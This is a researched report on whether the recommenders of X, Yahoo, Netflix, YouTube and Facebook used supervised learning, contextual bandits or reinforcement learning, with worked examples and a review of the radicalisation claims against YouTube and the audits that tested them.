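Nobody outside X has confirmed that the public code matches what users get. In July 2026 Musk promised to let outside reviewers check this once X had published its entire codebase, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers trained and ran Phoenix themselves before the August release. Their test shows that the published scorer works, but not that the code matches the live feed. The evidence for a match is a statement by Keith Coleman,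 X's vice president of product, whom Pensler quotes in *Auf GitHub* as saying that the release contains the central code that retrieves posts and arranges them for each user.

### Verdicts for TikTok and X

| Component | Date | Class | Confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok ranking | 2021 | Supervised ranking | Medium | Internal document, in press reports |
| BytePlus Recommend | 2022 | Supervised, with online training | High | Liu and colleagues |
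| TikTok ranking | 2022 | Supervised, with online training | Low | Inference from Monolith |
| TikTok candidate generation | 2021 to 2022 | Cannot be determined | None | No description of training |
| TikTok, all components | 2026 | Cannot be determined | None | Older records only |
| Twitter ranking | Spring 2023 | Supervised ranking, hand-set weights | High | Published code and weights |
| X notification ranking | September 2025 | Supervised ranking | Medium | X's summary |
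| X ranking | January to August 2026 | Supervised ranking, hand-set weights | High | X's descriptions, Coleman |
| X search for strangers' posts | 2026 | Learned from data, method unknown | Medium | X's summary |
| X boost for small accounts | August 2026 | Rule-based exploration; a bandit if switched on | Low | *A Like Is Worth 0.5* |
| X ranking | October to December 2026 | Supervised ranking | Medium | August code, Musk's announcement |

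We know less about how X's ranker worked after August because X kept changing it. The viewing-time model that Musk announced in October still sounds like supervised learning, but it may not have reached every user.

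## Contextual bandits in use: Yahoo's front page and Netflix's artwork

X's published code includes an optional bandit, but it is switched off by default, so the code reveals little about how such systems behave. Yahoo and Netflix have described theirs in more detail. Yahoo's researchers tested bandits for choosing the lead story on the company's front page, using traffic from May 2009. By 2018, Netflix was using a bandit to choose the picture that advertises each film or series. That year, Black subscribers complained about the pictures they were shown. Whether this counts as a reinforcement learning incident depends on how broadly one uses the term.

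### How LinUCB picks a story

Yahoo's front page featured one large story from a pool that editors chose and refreshed every hour. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), Li, Chu and colleagues wanted to show each visitor the story they were most likely to click on. Stories came and went quickly and many visitors were new, so there was often little data to learn from.

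Their algorithm, LinUCB, keeps a separate linear formula for each article. It predicts the chance of a click from the context features, a list of numbers describing the visitor, and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = x·θ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x is the list of features and θ holds the article's coefficients, which the algorithm fits to past clicks. A is a matrix that records what kinds of visitor have already seen the article. The first term is the predicted click rate. The second is the bonus, which is large when few similar visitors have seen the article. Staff choose α, and a higher value means more exploration. (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", because the score is roughly the top of the range of plausible click rates.)

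Researchers at Yahoo started with more than 1,000 possible facts about each user, including gender, age band, location and past behaviour on its sites. They reduced these to six numbers. Five measured how closely the user resembled each of five groups of readers, and the sixth was a constant.

For a simple example, suppose that every visitor belongs entirely to one group, and leave out the constant. If n people in the group have seen an article, its predicted click rate is their clicks divided by n + 1, and its bonus is α/√(n + 1). A sports fan arrives, α is 1, and the pool holds two articles:

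| Article | Sports fans who saw it | Clicks | Predicted click rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match report | 99 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Cycling feature | 24 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

A greedy ranker would show her the match report. LinUCB shows her the cycling feature, because 24 showings are too few to rule out that sports fans like it. The cycling feature's score rises to 0.27 if she clicks and drops to 0.235 if she doesn't. The match report's score stays at 0.20 either way, because she wasn't shown it. If ten sports fans in a row ignore the cycling feature, its score drops below 0.20 and LinUCB shows the match report instead.

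LinUCB uses no randomness, so it always picks the same article given the same data and visitor. It explores only because of the bonus.

### What the Yahoo study measured

The researchers did not let LinUCB choose stories for live visitors in this study. For some visits in May 2009, Yahoo had picked the lead story at random from the pool and logged whether the visitor clicked. The researchers used about 4.7 million of these visits, from 1 May, to set each algorithm's exploration parameter. They then replayed about 36 million visits from 3 to 9 May. (The paper's abstract gives the size of the data as "over 33 million".)

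In the replay, each algorithm picked a story for each logged visit. If its pick matched the story that Yahoo had shown at random, the researchers counted the result and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise they skipped the visit. With 20 stories in the pool, about one visit in 20 would count. Because chance alone decides which visits match, the click rate over the matches is an unbiased estimate of the rate the algorithm would have achieved live, provided that visits are independent and come from a stable population. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) compared replay with live tests of several bandit algorithms on the same page and found that replay was accurate.

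LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than an epsilon-greedy algorithm that used no information about the visitor. Most of that gain probably came from the visitor information, because epsilon-greedy with the same user features gained 10.8%. LinUCB's exploration bonus mattered more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shared information between articles gained 20.1%, against 8.8% for the matching epsilon-greedy version.

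The researchers imagined Yahoo splitting its traffic, with the bandit learning on one part and the page using the bandit's estimates to make greedy choices on the rest. The 12.5% is for the greedy part, so the headline result of this well-known bandit study is for visitors who would have seen no experiments.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

Replay needs a log of random choices and discards most of it. Inverse-propensity weighting can use a log from any system that chose partly by chance, provided that the propensities are known. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, give the standard formula for estimating the average reward of a new policy from an old policy's log:

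V = (1/N) × the sum over all N records of r × π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

Here r is the logged reward, a is the action the old policy took, and the two π terms are the probabilities that the new and old policies would choose a. If the new policy always shows one particular article, a click on that article counts ten times wherever the old policy had a one-in-ten chance of showing it.

Suppose Yahoo wants to know what would happen if everybody saw the cycling feature. Half of 1,000 visitors are sports fans, and the old policy showed them the feature with probability 0.9. It showed it to other visitors with probability 0.1. The log contains 90 clicks from 450 showings to fans and 2 clicks from 50 showings to others. The raw click rate is 92 out of 500, or 18.4%, which is too high because the old policy had mostly picked people who like sport. Weighting corrects for this:

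(90 / 0.9 + 2 / 0.1) / 1,000 = (100 + 20) / 1,000 = 12%

This is the right answer, since fans click 20% of the time and others 4%. But the estimate is noisy, because one more click from the second group would raise it by a percentage point. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, also state the method's basic condition, that the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If an article was never shown, weighting the recorded clicks can't reveal how often people would have clicked on it.

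Logged propensities, the probabilities with which a system made each choice, are the clearest evidence of a bandit. A greedy ranker doesn't need them because it always shows the top item, so the probability would always be 1, and its click model can train without it. Engineers who log propensities almost certainly have a system that chooses partly at random, and they plan to learn from the results.

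There are exceptions in both directions. LinUCB on its own would also log a propensity of 1, so an investigator would have to look for the exploration bonus in its scoring formula. Full RL systems may log propensities too, as Facebook's Horizon does. Jeunen and Ustimenko add that production systems often randomise too little for good estimates, so companies run a separate, more random policy alongside them. The propensities then describe that separate policy, which most users may never encounter.

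### Netflix's artwork system

Netflix first described its artwork system in 2017. Quartz's *Why are black Netflix viewers seeing ads showing minor black characters* summarises the company's example, in which the artwork for *Good Will Hunting* would show Matt Damon with Minnie Driver to fans of romantic comedies and Robin Williams to comedy fans.

The fullest technical account from the period is a talk by a Netflix engineer, Basilico (2018), in *Artwork Personalization at Netflix*. The system worked in a cycle:

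1. Designers made several images for each title.
2. The bandit chose one image per title for each member's profile in advance, and the system stored the choices.
3. The app looked up the stored choice whenever it drew a page. At peak times Netflix handled more than 20 million image requests a second.
4. The system logged whether the image appeared and whether the member played the title.
5. Netflix matched the plays to the stored choices, retrained the model and published the new version.

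The context included the member, the device and the page. The action was the image, and the reward was what Basilico called "positive engagement". Watching and enjoying the title counted as good, and ignoring or abandoning it counted as bad. In the talk, Basilico mentioned LinUCB as one of several possible policies but did not say which one members got. By November 2018 Netflix had released the system to its more than 130 million members, and it helped most with lesser-known titles.

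For each choice, Netflix logged the image, the pool of candidates, the facts the model had used and an "Exploration Probability", or propensity. Slides in Data Council's *A Multi Armed Bandit Framework for Recommendations at Netflix* show the same field in the log of a second system, which recommended titles. Basilico listed reinforcement learning with delayed reward as future work, which is good evidence that the artwork system did not use full RL at the time.

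Netflix has since changed the system. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that also uses each image's visual content, so it can personalise images that nobody has seen yet. Every day it picks images for the roughly 500 titles that each profile is most likely to see. For other titles, members get the image that does best when Netflix shows the options at random. Netflix still randomises images for a small share of traffic and logs the exact probability of each choice.

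### The 2018 complaint

On 18 October 2018 the podcast creator Stacia L. Brown asked other Black Netflix users on Twitter whether their queues also showed posters with "the Black cast members on them", according to Colorlines' *Is Netflix Misleading You Based on Your Race?*. Her example was *Like Father*, which stars the white actors Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer. The poster she saw showed Leonard Ouzts and Blaire Brooks, two Black actors who by her estimate had perhaps ten minutes on screen. Users found similar posters for *Set It Up*, *Sierra Burgess Is a Loser* and *The Good Cop*. Quartz reports that Kelly Quantrill, a white user, saw mostly white cast members on the posters for the same productions.

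Netflix denied using demographics to choose artwork. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Netflix denies tailoring its movie promotions based on race* (2018), the company said, "We don't ask members for their race, gender or ethnicity", and "The only information we use is a member's viewing history." Brown replied that she was not surprised but that the practice "alienates consumers", and noted that other Black users felt they had been "tricked" into watching.

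Neither article attributes the pictures to reinforcement learning. The Star mentions algorithms and constant testing. Quartz writes that Netflix personalises with "A/B testing", which is not quite the right term for a bandit.

Netflix's denial and the users' complaint can both be true. Suppose *Like Father* has two pictures, one showing its stars and the other showing the two supporting actors. Members who often watch films with Black leads play it 3% of the time when they see the stars and 5% when they see the supporting actors. For other members, the figures are 4% and 2%. A model that uses only viewing history will show the first group the supporting actors and the second group the stars. If Black members are more common in the first group, they will see the supporting actors more often, even though the data doesn't include race.

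Basilico's talk gives some support to this explanation by listing preferences for cast members as one reason to personalise artwork. Gershon (2026), in *Under the Cover of Blackness*, created Netflix profiles with different viewing histories and found that they got distinct patterns of racial representation. This exploratory pilot studied a later version of the system, so it supports the mechanism but cannot confirm what happened to Brown.

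### What the bandit contributed

The bandit's contribution was to collect data through exploration and keep it up to date. To learn that some members respond better to the supporting actors, Netflix had to show those members a picture of them. If staff had chosen the picture of the stars for everybody, the log would have held no plays for the alternative, and a supervised model would have had no data from which to learn who preferred it.

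A supervised system could have chosen the same pictures. Netflix could have shown images at random for a month, trained a click model on the results and then always shown the image with the highest predicted click rate. In the invented example, that model would learn the same four percentages. The greedy policy in Basilico's talk worked much this way, with one supervised model per image.

Random exploration might also explain a single odd picture, but it is less likely to explain several in one member's queue. However, people who look for examples will find some by chance. Netflix could have checked, because it logged the exploration probability for each picture. In its public statement, Netflix described only what data the system used.

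Somebody at Netflix had to approve the picture of two minor characters as an advertisement for the film before any algorithm could show it. A rule that every image must feature a main character would probably have prevented the complaint, whatever kind of system chose the image.

| Component | Date | Class | Confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB on Yahoo's front page | May 2009 | Contextual bandit, tested on logs only | High | Li and colleagues |
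| Netflix artwork | October 2018 | Contextual bandit, exact algorithm unknown | High | Basilico, The Star |
| Netflix artwork | August 2026 | Contextual bandit with mostly greedy choices | Medium | Kong and colleagues |

### Why bandits get both labels

Contextual bandits use trial and error, as reinforcement learning does. The Yahoo paper on evaluation calls the contextual bandit a "subclass of reinforcement learning problems", and the LinUCB paper lists "associative reinforcement learning" among the problem's other names.

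The case for the other label is that bandits often use supervised learning to fit their models. LinUCB, for example, uses ridge regression, a standard method for predicting a number from data. According to the evaluation paper, bandits also don't need "temporal credit assignment", the step in which full RL credits an early action with later rewards.

Basilico compared the two kinds of feedback using photographs of dogs. A supervised learner that calls a dog a cat is given the correct label, "dog". A bandit that makes the same mistake gets a reward of 0, so it learns that "cat" was wrong but not which label was right.

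Netflix's 2018 artwork system counts as reinforcement learning under a broad but accepted definition. That label could lead readers to think the system planned ahead, a misunderstanding that the term "contextual bandit" avoids.

### Which failures a bandit can have

A bandit can be used to maximize clicks. In the Yahoo study, the reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so a misleading headline that drew more clicks would have scored higher. A bandit may find such a headline faster than a supervised ranker would, because it tries articles that its model does not yet rate highly. A journalist's statement that an algorithm "discovered" that people click on something therefore fits a bandit better than it fits Facebook's News Feed.

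Contextual bandits can also explore too little. When Li and colleagues set the exploration parameter too low, the algorithms failed to identify good articles and got fewer clicks. A good article can do badly at first by chance. One with a true click rate of 10% has about a 12% chance of getting no clicks in its first 20 showings, and a system that hardly explores may then drop it permanently. Too much exploration wastes showings on poor articles, which makes the page worse for the people who see them.

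A bandit can also attribute a reward to the wrong cause. Basilico asked whether a member who plays a film was responding to the artwork or to the recommendation itself. A bandit that gets this wrong will learn to favour pictures that had no effect on what members played.

A bandit's objective gives no credit for changing what a user will want later. Suppose a run of angry stories makes a reader more likely to click on angry stories next week. The bandit will get those clicks, but its training won't credit them to the earlier stories. It may change people's tastes by accident and then serve the new tastes, but its training doesn't push it to change them.

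Ignoring delayed effects can also lead a bandit to make worse choices. Suppose an accurate picture leads 50 of 1,000 members to play a film. A misleading one leads 60 to play it, but six of them feel tricked and cancel their subscriptions a month later. A bandit that counts only plays would select the misleading picture. Full RL with a long enough horizon could count the lost viewing against that picture and select the accurate one.

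Netflix has a partial remedy. Kong and colleagues weight each training example by the estimated value of that type of interaction for members' long-term satisfaction. But interactions of the same type get the same weight, so a play by a member who felt tricked counts as much as a play by one who was pleased.

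## YouTube: supervised ranking first, reinforcement learning from 2018

In 2018, Netflix's engineers still listed reinforcement learning with delayed reward as future work. By the end of that year, YouTube was using it in one of the programs that pick candidate videos for its home page and the panel beside each video. *The Making of a YouTube Radical*, a front-page New York Times story from 2019, described this system in its account of a young man's drift into far-right politics. The story named reinforcement learning, and YouTube confirmed using it. But the young man moved to the right years before the first public record of the system.

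### Watch time, from 2012 to 2016

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that attracted clicks, even if people then abandoned them. In March 2012 the company changed its suggested videos to favour watch time, and that October it announced the same change for search. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to a 2021 YouTube post.

In one of its 2012 announcements, YouTube said it wanted to suggest videos that would lengthen the whole viewing session, including "successive views thereafter". That aim sounds like reinforcement learning, but the announcement doesn't describe any training. Staff could have pursued the aim by calculating how long people usually stayed after each video and favouring the videos with the highest averages.

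The method is much better documented from 2016. The New York Times reports that Google Brain, an AI research group at YouTube's parent company, began rebuilding the recommender around neural networks in 2015. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes the new system, in which one network selected candidate videos and another ranked them.

The ranking network predicted watch time with a weighted logistic regression. An ordinary logistic regression trained on clicks learns the odds of a click, which are the showings with a click divided by the showings without one. YouTube weighted each clicked showing by the time the user then spent watching, and gave every other showing a weight of 1. The odds then become:

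odds = total time watched / number of showings without a click

Suppose YouTube shows a cookery lesson 1,000 times, and 50 people click and watch for 4 minutes on average. The odds are 200 minutes watched divided by 950 showings without a click, or about 0.21, close to the true average of 0.20 minutes per showing. A clip with a misleading title gets 100 clicks from 1,000 showings, but people watch for only a minute on average, so its odds are 100 / 900, or about 0.11. The watch-time model therefore ranks the lesson above the clip, while a click model would do the opposite.

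YouTube's earlier system used supervised ranking. The training label was the time a user spent on the video itself, so a video got no credit for whatever the user watched next.

### How the REINFORCE system learned

The first public record of reinforcement learning in YouTube's recommender is *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019), which Google researchers posted in December 2018 and presented at a conference the following February. The paper adapts REINFORCE, a general RL algorithm, to nominate videos.

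| Element | In YouTube's system |
|---|---|
| State | A list of numbers summarising the user's history, which a neural network updates after each event |
| Action | Recommending one video out of millions |
| Reward | A number reflecting what the user did, or zero if the user did not click |
| Return | Discounted rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours |

The policy gives each video a probability, which is higher the better the video's own list of numbers matches the user's. For each logged recommendation, training changes the policy in proportion to

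R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here R is the return that followed, and moving the policy's parameters in the direction ∇ log π(a | s) raises the probability of video a in state s.

Suppose the reward is minutes watched and the discount factor is 0.9 (both invented). One viewer watches a music video for 5 minutes and leaves. Another watches a 3-minute introduction to chess and then two chess games of 10 minutes each. R is 5 for the music video and 3 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 10 = 20.1 for the introduction, so training pushes up the probability of recommending the introduction about four times as hard. The 2016 ranker would have favoured the music video, because its label would be 5 minutes and the introduction's only 3.

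### Correcting for the old recommenders

Engineers could not release a new version of the policy after every update, so they trained it on logs that came mostly from other recommenders. Without a correction, the policy would learn to favour a video partly because those recommenders had shown it often.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation of ten items with rewards from 1 to 10. The old policy chose the worst items most often. An uncorrected learner chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy chose it, so it picks the best item less than 5% of the time. With the correction, it learns to pick the best item every time.

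The correction multiplies each update by π(a | s) / β(a | s), the ratio used in inverse-propensity weighting, where β is the probability that the old mix of recommenders would choose the video. YouTube had not logged these probabilities, so Chen and colleagues estimated β with a second output of the same neural network. They also capped the ratio at about 20 so that a few chance clicks on rarely shown videos could not dominate training.

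A further factor adapts the update to pages that show several videos at once:

K × (1 − π(a | s))^(K − 1)

YouTube set K to 16. For a video that the policy almost never picks, the factor is close to 16, so training raises its probability quickly. At a probability of 10% the factor is about 3.3, and at 30% it is below 0.1. Once a video is likely to appear on the page, training barely raises its probability further, which leaves room for other videos.

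### Why the system was close to a bandit

An exact correction would also have to account for every later choice, because a new policy that recommends something different now will probably also recommend different things an hour later, when the user has watched different videos. This requires multiplying together one ratio per choice, and the product can become enormous. If the new policy were twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten logged choices, the combined weight would be 1,024.

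Chen and colleagues therefore kept only the ratio for the current choice and accepted some bias. As a result, R measures what followed a recommendation under the old recommenders, not what would follow under the new policy. A contextual bandit would learn in much the same way if its reward were the next few hours of viewing. To handle whole pages, the researchers also assumed that a user interacts with at most one video per page and a video's return does not depend on the videos around it.

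The system still counts as full RL, because it learned a policy to maximise a discounted sum of rewards and credited each video with what the user did afterwards. YouTube also retrained it continuously on data less than a day old, so some of its training data came from recent versions of the policy.

For claims about radicalisation, the short horizon matters more than these approximations. A video someone watched at 8 p.m. could get credit for what they watched at midnight, but not for what they watched a year later. The policy might still have shifted people's tastes a little each evening, and small shifts can add up, but training did not reward the long-term change.

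### The live experiments

Chen and colleagues tested each change on YouTube users:

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on exploratory data | +0.07% | Not given |
| Correction for the old recommenders | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Factor for whole pages | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The system explored cautiously because picking at random from the whole catalogue would probably have produced inappropriate recommendations. It kept some of its top-rated videos and drew the rest from others it also rated highly. Only 5% of users got these recommendations in the test. The correction for the old recommenders nearly tripled the share of nominations going to videos outside the most-nominated group.

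Each of these experiments compared two versions of the REINFORCE system with the same reward, rather than comparing reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The gains therefore do not show how much YouTube benefited from looking hours ahead. A comparison with a version that had a discount factor of 0 would have been more informative.

### The separate ranking model

The REINFORCE system was one of many candidate generators, and a separate model ranked the videos they nominated. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes the ranker that YouTube tested that year. It used supervised learning on logged behaviour to predict clicks, time spent, likes, ratings and dismissals. A formula multiplied these predictions together, using weights that staff had tuned by hand. The paper lists no prediction about what the user would watch afterwards.

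The ranking paper also uses the term "propensity score", which could mislead an investigator. The term refers to an estimate of how much a video's position on the page affects clicks. The engineers learned this estimate from ordinary logs, without running a randomized experiment.

Another Google paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (May 2019), supports the same reading. It calls YouTube's existing policy "myopic" because it scored videos by their immediate predicted engagement. The researchers tested an RL alternative on YouTube that added up expected engagement over several days. The test shows that Google was interested in using RL for ranking, but not that YouTube adopted it then.

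### YouTube in 2025 and 2026

Papers from 2025 and 2026 describe almost the reverse arrangement, with a supervised candidate generator and reinforcement learning in the ranking. *PLUM* (2025) describes a system, already in use at YouTube, that adapts a language model to generate codes for the videos it nominates. YouTube trained the model for this task with supervised fine-tuning. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (February 2026), which covers AI agents that improve YouTube's models, calls the production model that ranks videos on the watch page "an RL model". The label does not prove that the model used full RL, since Pinterest's engineers used the same term for a one-step system.

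*Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (September 2026) shows how supervised learning and RL can work together. A large model predicts whether a user will click, save or dismiss something. A policy derived from an RL algorithm takes these predictions as part of its state and chooses an action, such as whether to send a notification. An investigator who found only the prediction model would probably classify the whole system as supervised.

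The change in ranking is hard to date. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Gilmer, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that makes several predictions for YouTube's recommendations. Its scores might have determined the order directly, or an RL policy might have used them. YouTube could have moved its watch-page ranking to RL at any time between 2019 and February 2026.

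YouTube's public statements don't establish whether the system uses RL. PPC Land reports that Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said in a September 2026 interview that the system's objective is long-term user value. He added that the weight of each signal varies between people and, for the same person, over time. An undated YouTube help page also lists "long-term viewer satisfaction" as a goal. Both statements are consistent with RL, but also with a supervised system that predicts return visits.

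| Component | Date | Class | Confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested videos | 2012 | Cannot be determined | None | YouTube's stated aims |
| Ranking | September 2015 | Supervised ranking | Medium | Covington and Adams, a year later |
| Ranking | 2016 | Supervised ranking by watch time | High | Covington and Adams, The New York Times |
| One of many candidate generators | December 2018 | Full RL, horizon of 4 to 10 hours | High | Chen and colleagues, YouTube's confirmation |
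| Ranking | 2019 | Supervised ranking, hand-set weights | High | Kumthekar and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* |
| PLUM candidate generator | October 2025 | Supervised learning | Medium | *PLUM* |
| Watch-page ranking | February 2026 | Contextual bandit or full RL | Medium | *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* |
| Notification decisions | September 2026 | RL-derived policy using supervised predictions | Medium | *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* |

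### The New York Times story of June 2019

Kevin Roose's story is about Caleb Cain, a college dropout from West Virginia. In late 2014, YouTube recommended Cain a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a talk show host with right-wing views. Cain watched more and more right-wing creators over the next two years, and Roose writes that his transformation was complete by election night in November 2016. In 2018, videos by left-wing creators began to appear in his recommendations, and they eventually helped change his mind again.

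Roose learned about the RL system from a recorded conference talk with fewer than a thousand views. According to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube’s ‘rabbit hole’ recommendation algorithm* (2019), he asked experts to translate the talk into everyday language. The speaker was Minmin Chen, the first author of the REINFORCE paper. She called the system YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said it had raised views across the site by nearly 1%. She also said that "we can really lead the users toward a different state", as opposed to recommending familiar content.

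The story described "Reinforce" as "a kind of long-term addiction machine" that predicted which recommendations would expand people's tastes and keep them watching. YouTube confirmed that it used reinforcement learning but disputed that this was its most successful change in two years. A spokesman said it was meant to make recommendations more accurate by countering a bias towards popular videos. Karl Higley, an engineer who works on recommender systems, also disputed the newspaper's reading.

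In the published design, the correction for the old recommenders counters a bias towards videos that YouTube has already shown often, as the spokesman said, but the system also aimed for more than the next click, as Roose said. In RL, "state" is a technical term, and a user's state changes after any video, so Chen's remark is less sinister than it sounds. "Long-term addiction" is hard to reconcile with a horizon of 4 to 10 hours and a gain of less than 1%.

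The dates are stronger evidence against blaming reinforcement learning for Cain's radicalisation. If Chen was right in February 2019 that the launch was the best in two years, it happened no earlier than about February 2017. By then Cain's turn to the right was complete, though he explored more extreme channels after the election. The left-wing videos of 2018 fit the system's possible launch dates better, but nothing in the story shows that it recommended them.

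Roose's story is easy to read as saying that Reinforce radicalised Cain, though Roose did not claim this. Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube’s algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, opened with Chen's remark and moved directly to Cain's history, without saying that most of that history predated Reinforce.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 263* relies only on the New York Times story and dates the incident to 1 September 2015. That is more than three years before the first record of RL in YouTube's recommender, so the ranker running then was probably supervised. The entry's description refers to "personalization and recommendation algorithms" and does not mention reinforcement learning.

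A different algorithm might not have prevented Cain's radicalisation. Munger, in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, asks how different it would have had to be to do so. Cain also saw Molyneux on Joe Rogan's popular podcast, and people found new creators through human recommendations long before platforms automated them.

### Other radicalisation claims by date

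Several other well-known claims about YouTube predate the REINFORCE paper. The Markup traces them to Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who studied what the site recommended after searches for "Trump" or "Clinton". Reason (2022) collects later examples from the press, and Berkman Klein Center (2019) summarises research by Jonas Kaiser and Yasodara Córdova.

| Claim | Date | What YouTube was running |
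|---|---|---|
| Chaslot: many recommendations were "divisive and fake news" | 2016 election | Supervised ranking, no record of RL |
| Zeynep Tufekci: "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer" | March 2018 | Probably supervised ranking, possibly RL in one candidate generator |
| The Daily Beast: "far-right radicalization factory" | 2018 | Probably supervised ranking, possibly RL in one candidate generator |
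| Kaiser and Córdova: recommendations push users towards extremist content | August 2019 | Supervised ranking, RL in one candidate generator |
| MIT Technology Review: the algorithm seems to funnel people to alt-right videos | 2020 | RL in one candidate generator, ranking probably still supervised |

The quoted claims are about YouTube's algorithm or recommendations in general, so it would be wrong to cite them as claims about reinforcement learning (RL). For the last two, RL was probably in use, but that alone does not show that it nominated the videos.

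### What the audits found

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) tested the radicalisation claims by analysing 330,925 videos from 349 channels and more than 72 million comments. It found that commenters often moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. The study also collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019. Video recommendations led easily to the "alt-lite", a milder relative of the alt-right, but alt-right videos were reachable only through channel recommendations. The comments don't show why people moved, and the collected recommendations were not personalised.

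Evidence from real viewers points more to their own preferences than to YouTube's recommendations. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. It found that far-right viewers were a small and stable share of those who watched news on the site, and it found no evidence that recommendations systematically led people to far-right videos.

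Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues recorded what 1,181 Americans watched and what YouTube recommended to them in 2020. Ovide (2022) reported in *The YouTube Rabbit Hole Is Nuanced* that YouTube rarely suggested extreme videos to people who had shown little interest in them. In the version of the study published in 2023, most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group of people who already held strong racial and gender resentments. Many subscribed to these channels or arrived through links from other sites. The data were collected, though, after YouTube started demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, in 2019.

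Other researchers used automated accounts, whose viewing history they could control. Haroon and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 of them for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts followed them, but a growing share came from channels that the researchers classed as problematic. Although that share peaked at 2.5%, about 36% of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation.

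*Causally estimating the role of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) compared two kinds of automated account. Both began with a real person's viewing history. Some then continued with the videos that the person had watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average the second group watched less partisan material, especially when the person had watched a lot of it. After an account switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations took about 30 videos to stop reflecting its earlier viewing. Supervised learning or RL could produce this delay, because both can use recent history as an input.

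The most direct evidence on opinions comes from a 2025 study by Naijia Liu and colleagues, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a video site that resembled YouTube and varied the political slant of its recommendations in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. Participants' policy views changed little, but the exposure was short, so the experiments do not rule out an effect over years like the one Cain described.

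### Can any audit isolate reinforcement learning?

None of these audits can separate the effect of RL from that of supervised ranking. The researchers saw only the final recommendations, after many candidate generators had nominated videos and another model had ordered them. They could not tell which generator had nominated a particular video, or whether another would have nominated it anyway.

Comparing the years before and after the launch would not solve this. YouTube has not published an exact launch date, and it started demoting borderline videos soon after the REINFORCE paper appeared. YouTube says the demotions led to a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. A change that large would make any effect of RL on extreme content in the same period very hard to detect.

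YouTube could run the necessary experiment by randomly assigning some users to the usual REINFORCE system and others to a version with a discount factor of 0, then comparing how much extreme content each group saw over several months. Chen and colleagues ran live experiments of this kind, but their published results covered viewing time and the number and popularity of videos, not the videos' politics.

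## Recommenders and notification systems that do use reinforcement learning

By November 2018, Facebook was using full reinforcement learning (RL) to decide whether to send some of its notifications. The first public record of RL at YouTube dates from a month later. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, later used RL to bring people back to the app sooner. Engineers at both Facebook and Kuaishou published the state, action and reward, so nobody has to infer the method from how the system behaved.

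### Facebook's notifications

Facebook used to filter push notifications with supervised models that predicted the chance of a click or a "meaningful interaction", and it used a weighted sum of these predictions to decide which notifications to send. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) says this method did not capture a notification's incremental value, meaning the value it adds beyond what the person would have done anyway. Facebook therefore trained a deep Q-network to estimate the return from sending or not sending each notification.

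| Element | In Facebook's system |
|---|---|
| State | Features of the person and of the notification waiting to go out |
| Action | Send or drop |
| Reward | Interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for sending |
| Next state | The same person's next candidate notification |

The system sends a notification if

sigmoid(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5.

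Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the penalty for sending is 0.3. One user opens Facebook every hour and has a 40% chance of clicking on a notification. Her expected future activity is worth 10.0 without the notification and 10.1 with it. After the penalty, Q(send) is 9.8 and Q(drop) is 10.0, so the system drops the notification. Another user rarely visits and has a 10% chance of clicking, but the notification would raise his expected activity from 1.0 to 1.9. Q(send) is 1.6 and Q(drop) is 1.0, so the system sends it. A filter based on clicks would favour the first user's notification.

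The first version of the policy learned from the old system's logs. Facebook then released it to some users and retrained it every day on tens of millions of records, with some exploration. In the live test, the policy at first performed as well as the supervised system, then overtook it as it learned by trial and error from its own decisions.

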